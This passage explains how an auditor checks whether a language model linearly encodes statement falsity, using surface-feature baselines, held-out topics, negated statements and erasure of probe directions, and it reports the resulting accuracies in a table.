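The surface baseline is more damaging, because a classifier that uses only the words, their spelling and the statement's probability under a small independent language model reaches 83%. These features are a natural confound, since false statements tend to be less common in text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that natural text mixes truth with style, topic and frequency. The auditor therefore selects 120 test statements in pairs, one true and one false, with similar wording and probability. On these, the baseline drops to 52%, while the probe still gets 88%. The label can still be decoded beyond what these surface features explain, but they account for part of the probe's original 94%.

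Next, the auditor trains on four topics and tests on the fifth. Average accuracy is 81%, but it ranges from 90% for inventors to 63% for translations, so the probe is acceptable as a detector only for topics it was trained on. On statements with "not", such as "Paris is not in France", accuracy is 38%. A score this far below chance suggests that the probe detects whether the two names belong together, and "not" reverses how that relates to falsity. The probe therefore did not find a representation of falsity as such.

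The auditor adds negated statements to the training data and repeats the test. On topics left out of training, accuracy is now 83% for statements with and without "not", while the surface baseline gets 54%. This supports the narrower claim that the model has a component tracking falsity across these topics and both kinds of sentence. The component may still be tracking something closely related to falsity, such as a contradiction between the statement and the fact the model recalls.

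Finally, the auditor asks the model whether each statement is true and intervenes on the activation at the statement's last token. New probes on the enlarged dataset start at 94%.

| Removed | Accuracy of a new probe | Model's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 90% |
| The probe's direction | 93% | 89% |
| 60 directions from repeated probing | 52% | 63% |
| 60 other directions with similar variance | 94% | 89% |

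If the auditor had stopped after removing one direction, the model would have seemed not to use the information. The new probe's accuracy of 93% shows that the information was still there. Removing 60 directions eliminates about two-thirds of the model's advantage over chance, while removing the comparison directions has almost no effect. The auditor can now claim that the model uses linearly readable information about falsity at this layer when asked whether a statement is true.

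The remaining 63% could come from earlier tokens, which the intervention did not touch, or from nonlinear traces. A new probe's near-chance accuracy also doesn't guarantee complete erasure, since 1,600 training examples may be too few for the probe to detect a weak remaining signal in 4,096 dimensions.

The auditor needs a separate test to find out whether the model uses the same information when the prompt doesn't ask about truth. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest why it might. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as they would be if errors were independent. A model can therefore predict text better by detecting that an earlier statement was false. In a small transformer trained on artificial facts, a true first fact raised the model's confidence in the second, and a false one lowered it. The auditor could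 place a false statement before an unrelated fact and check whether erasing the 60 directions restores the model's confidence in that fact. If it doesn't, the auditor still has evidence only that the model uses the information to answer the question.
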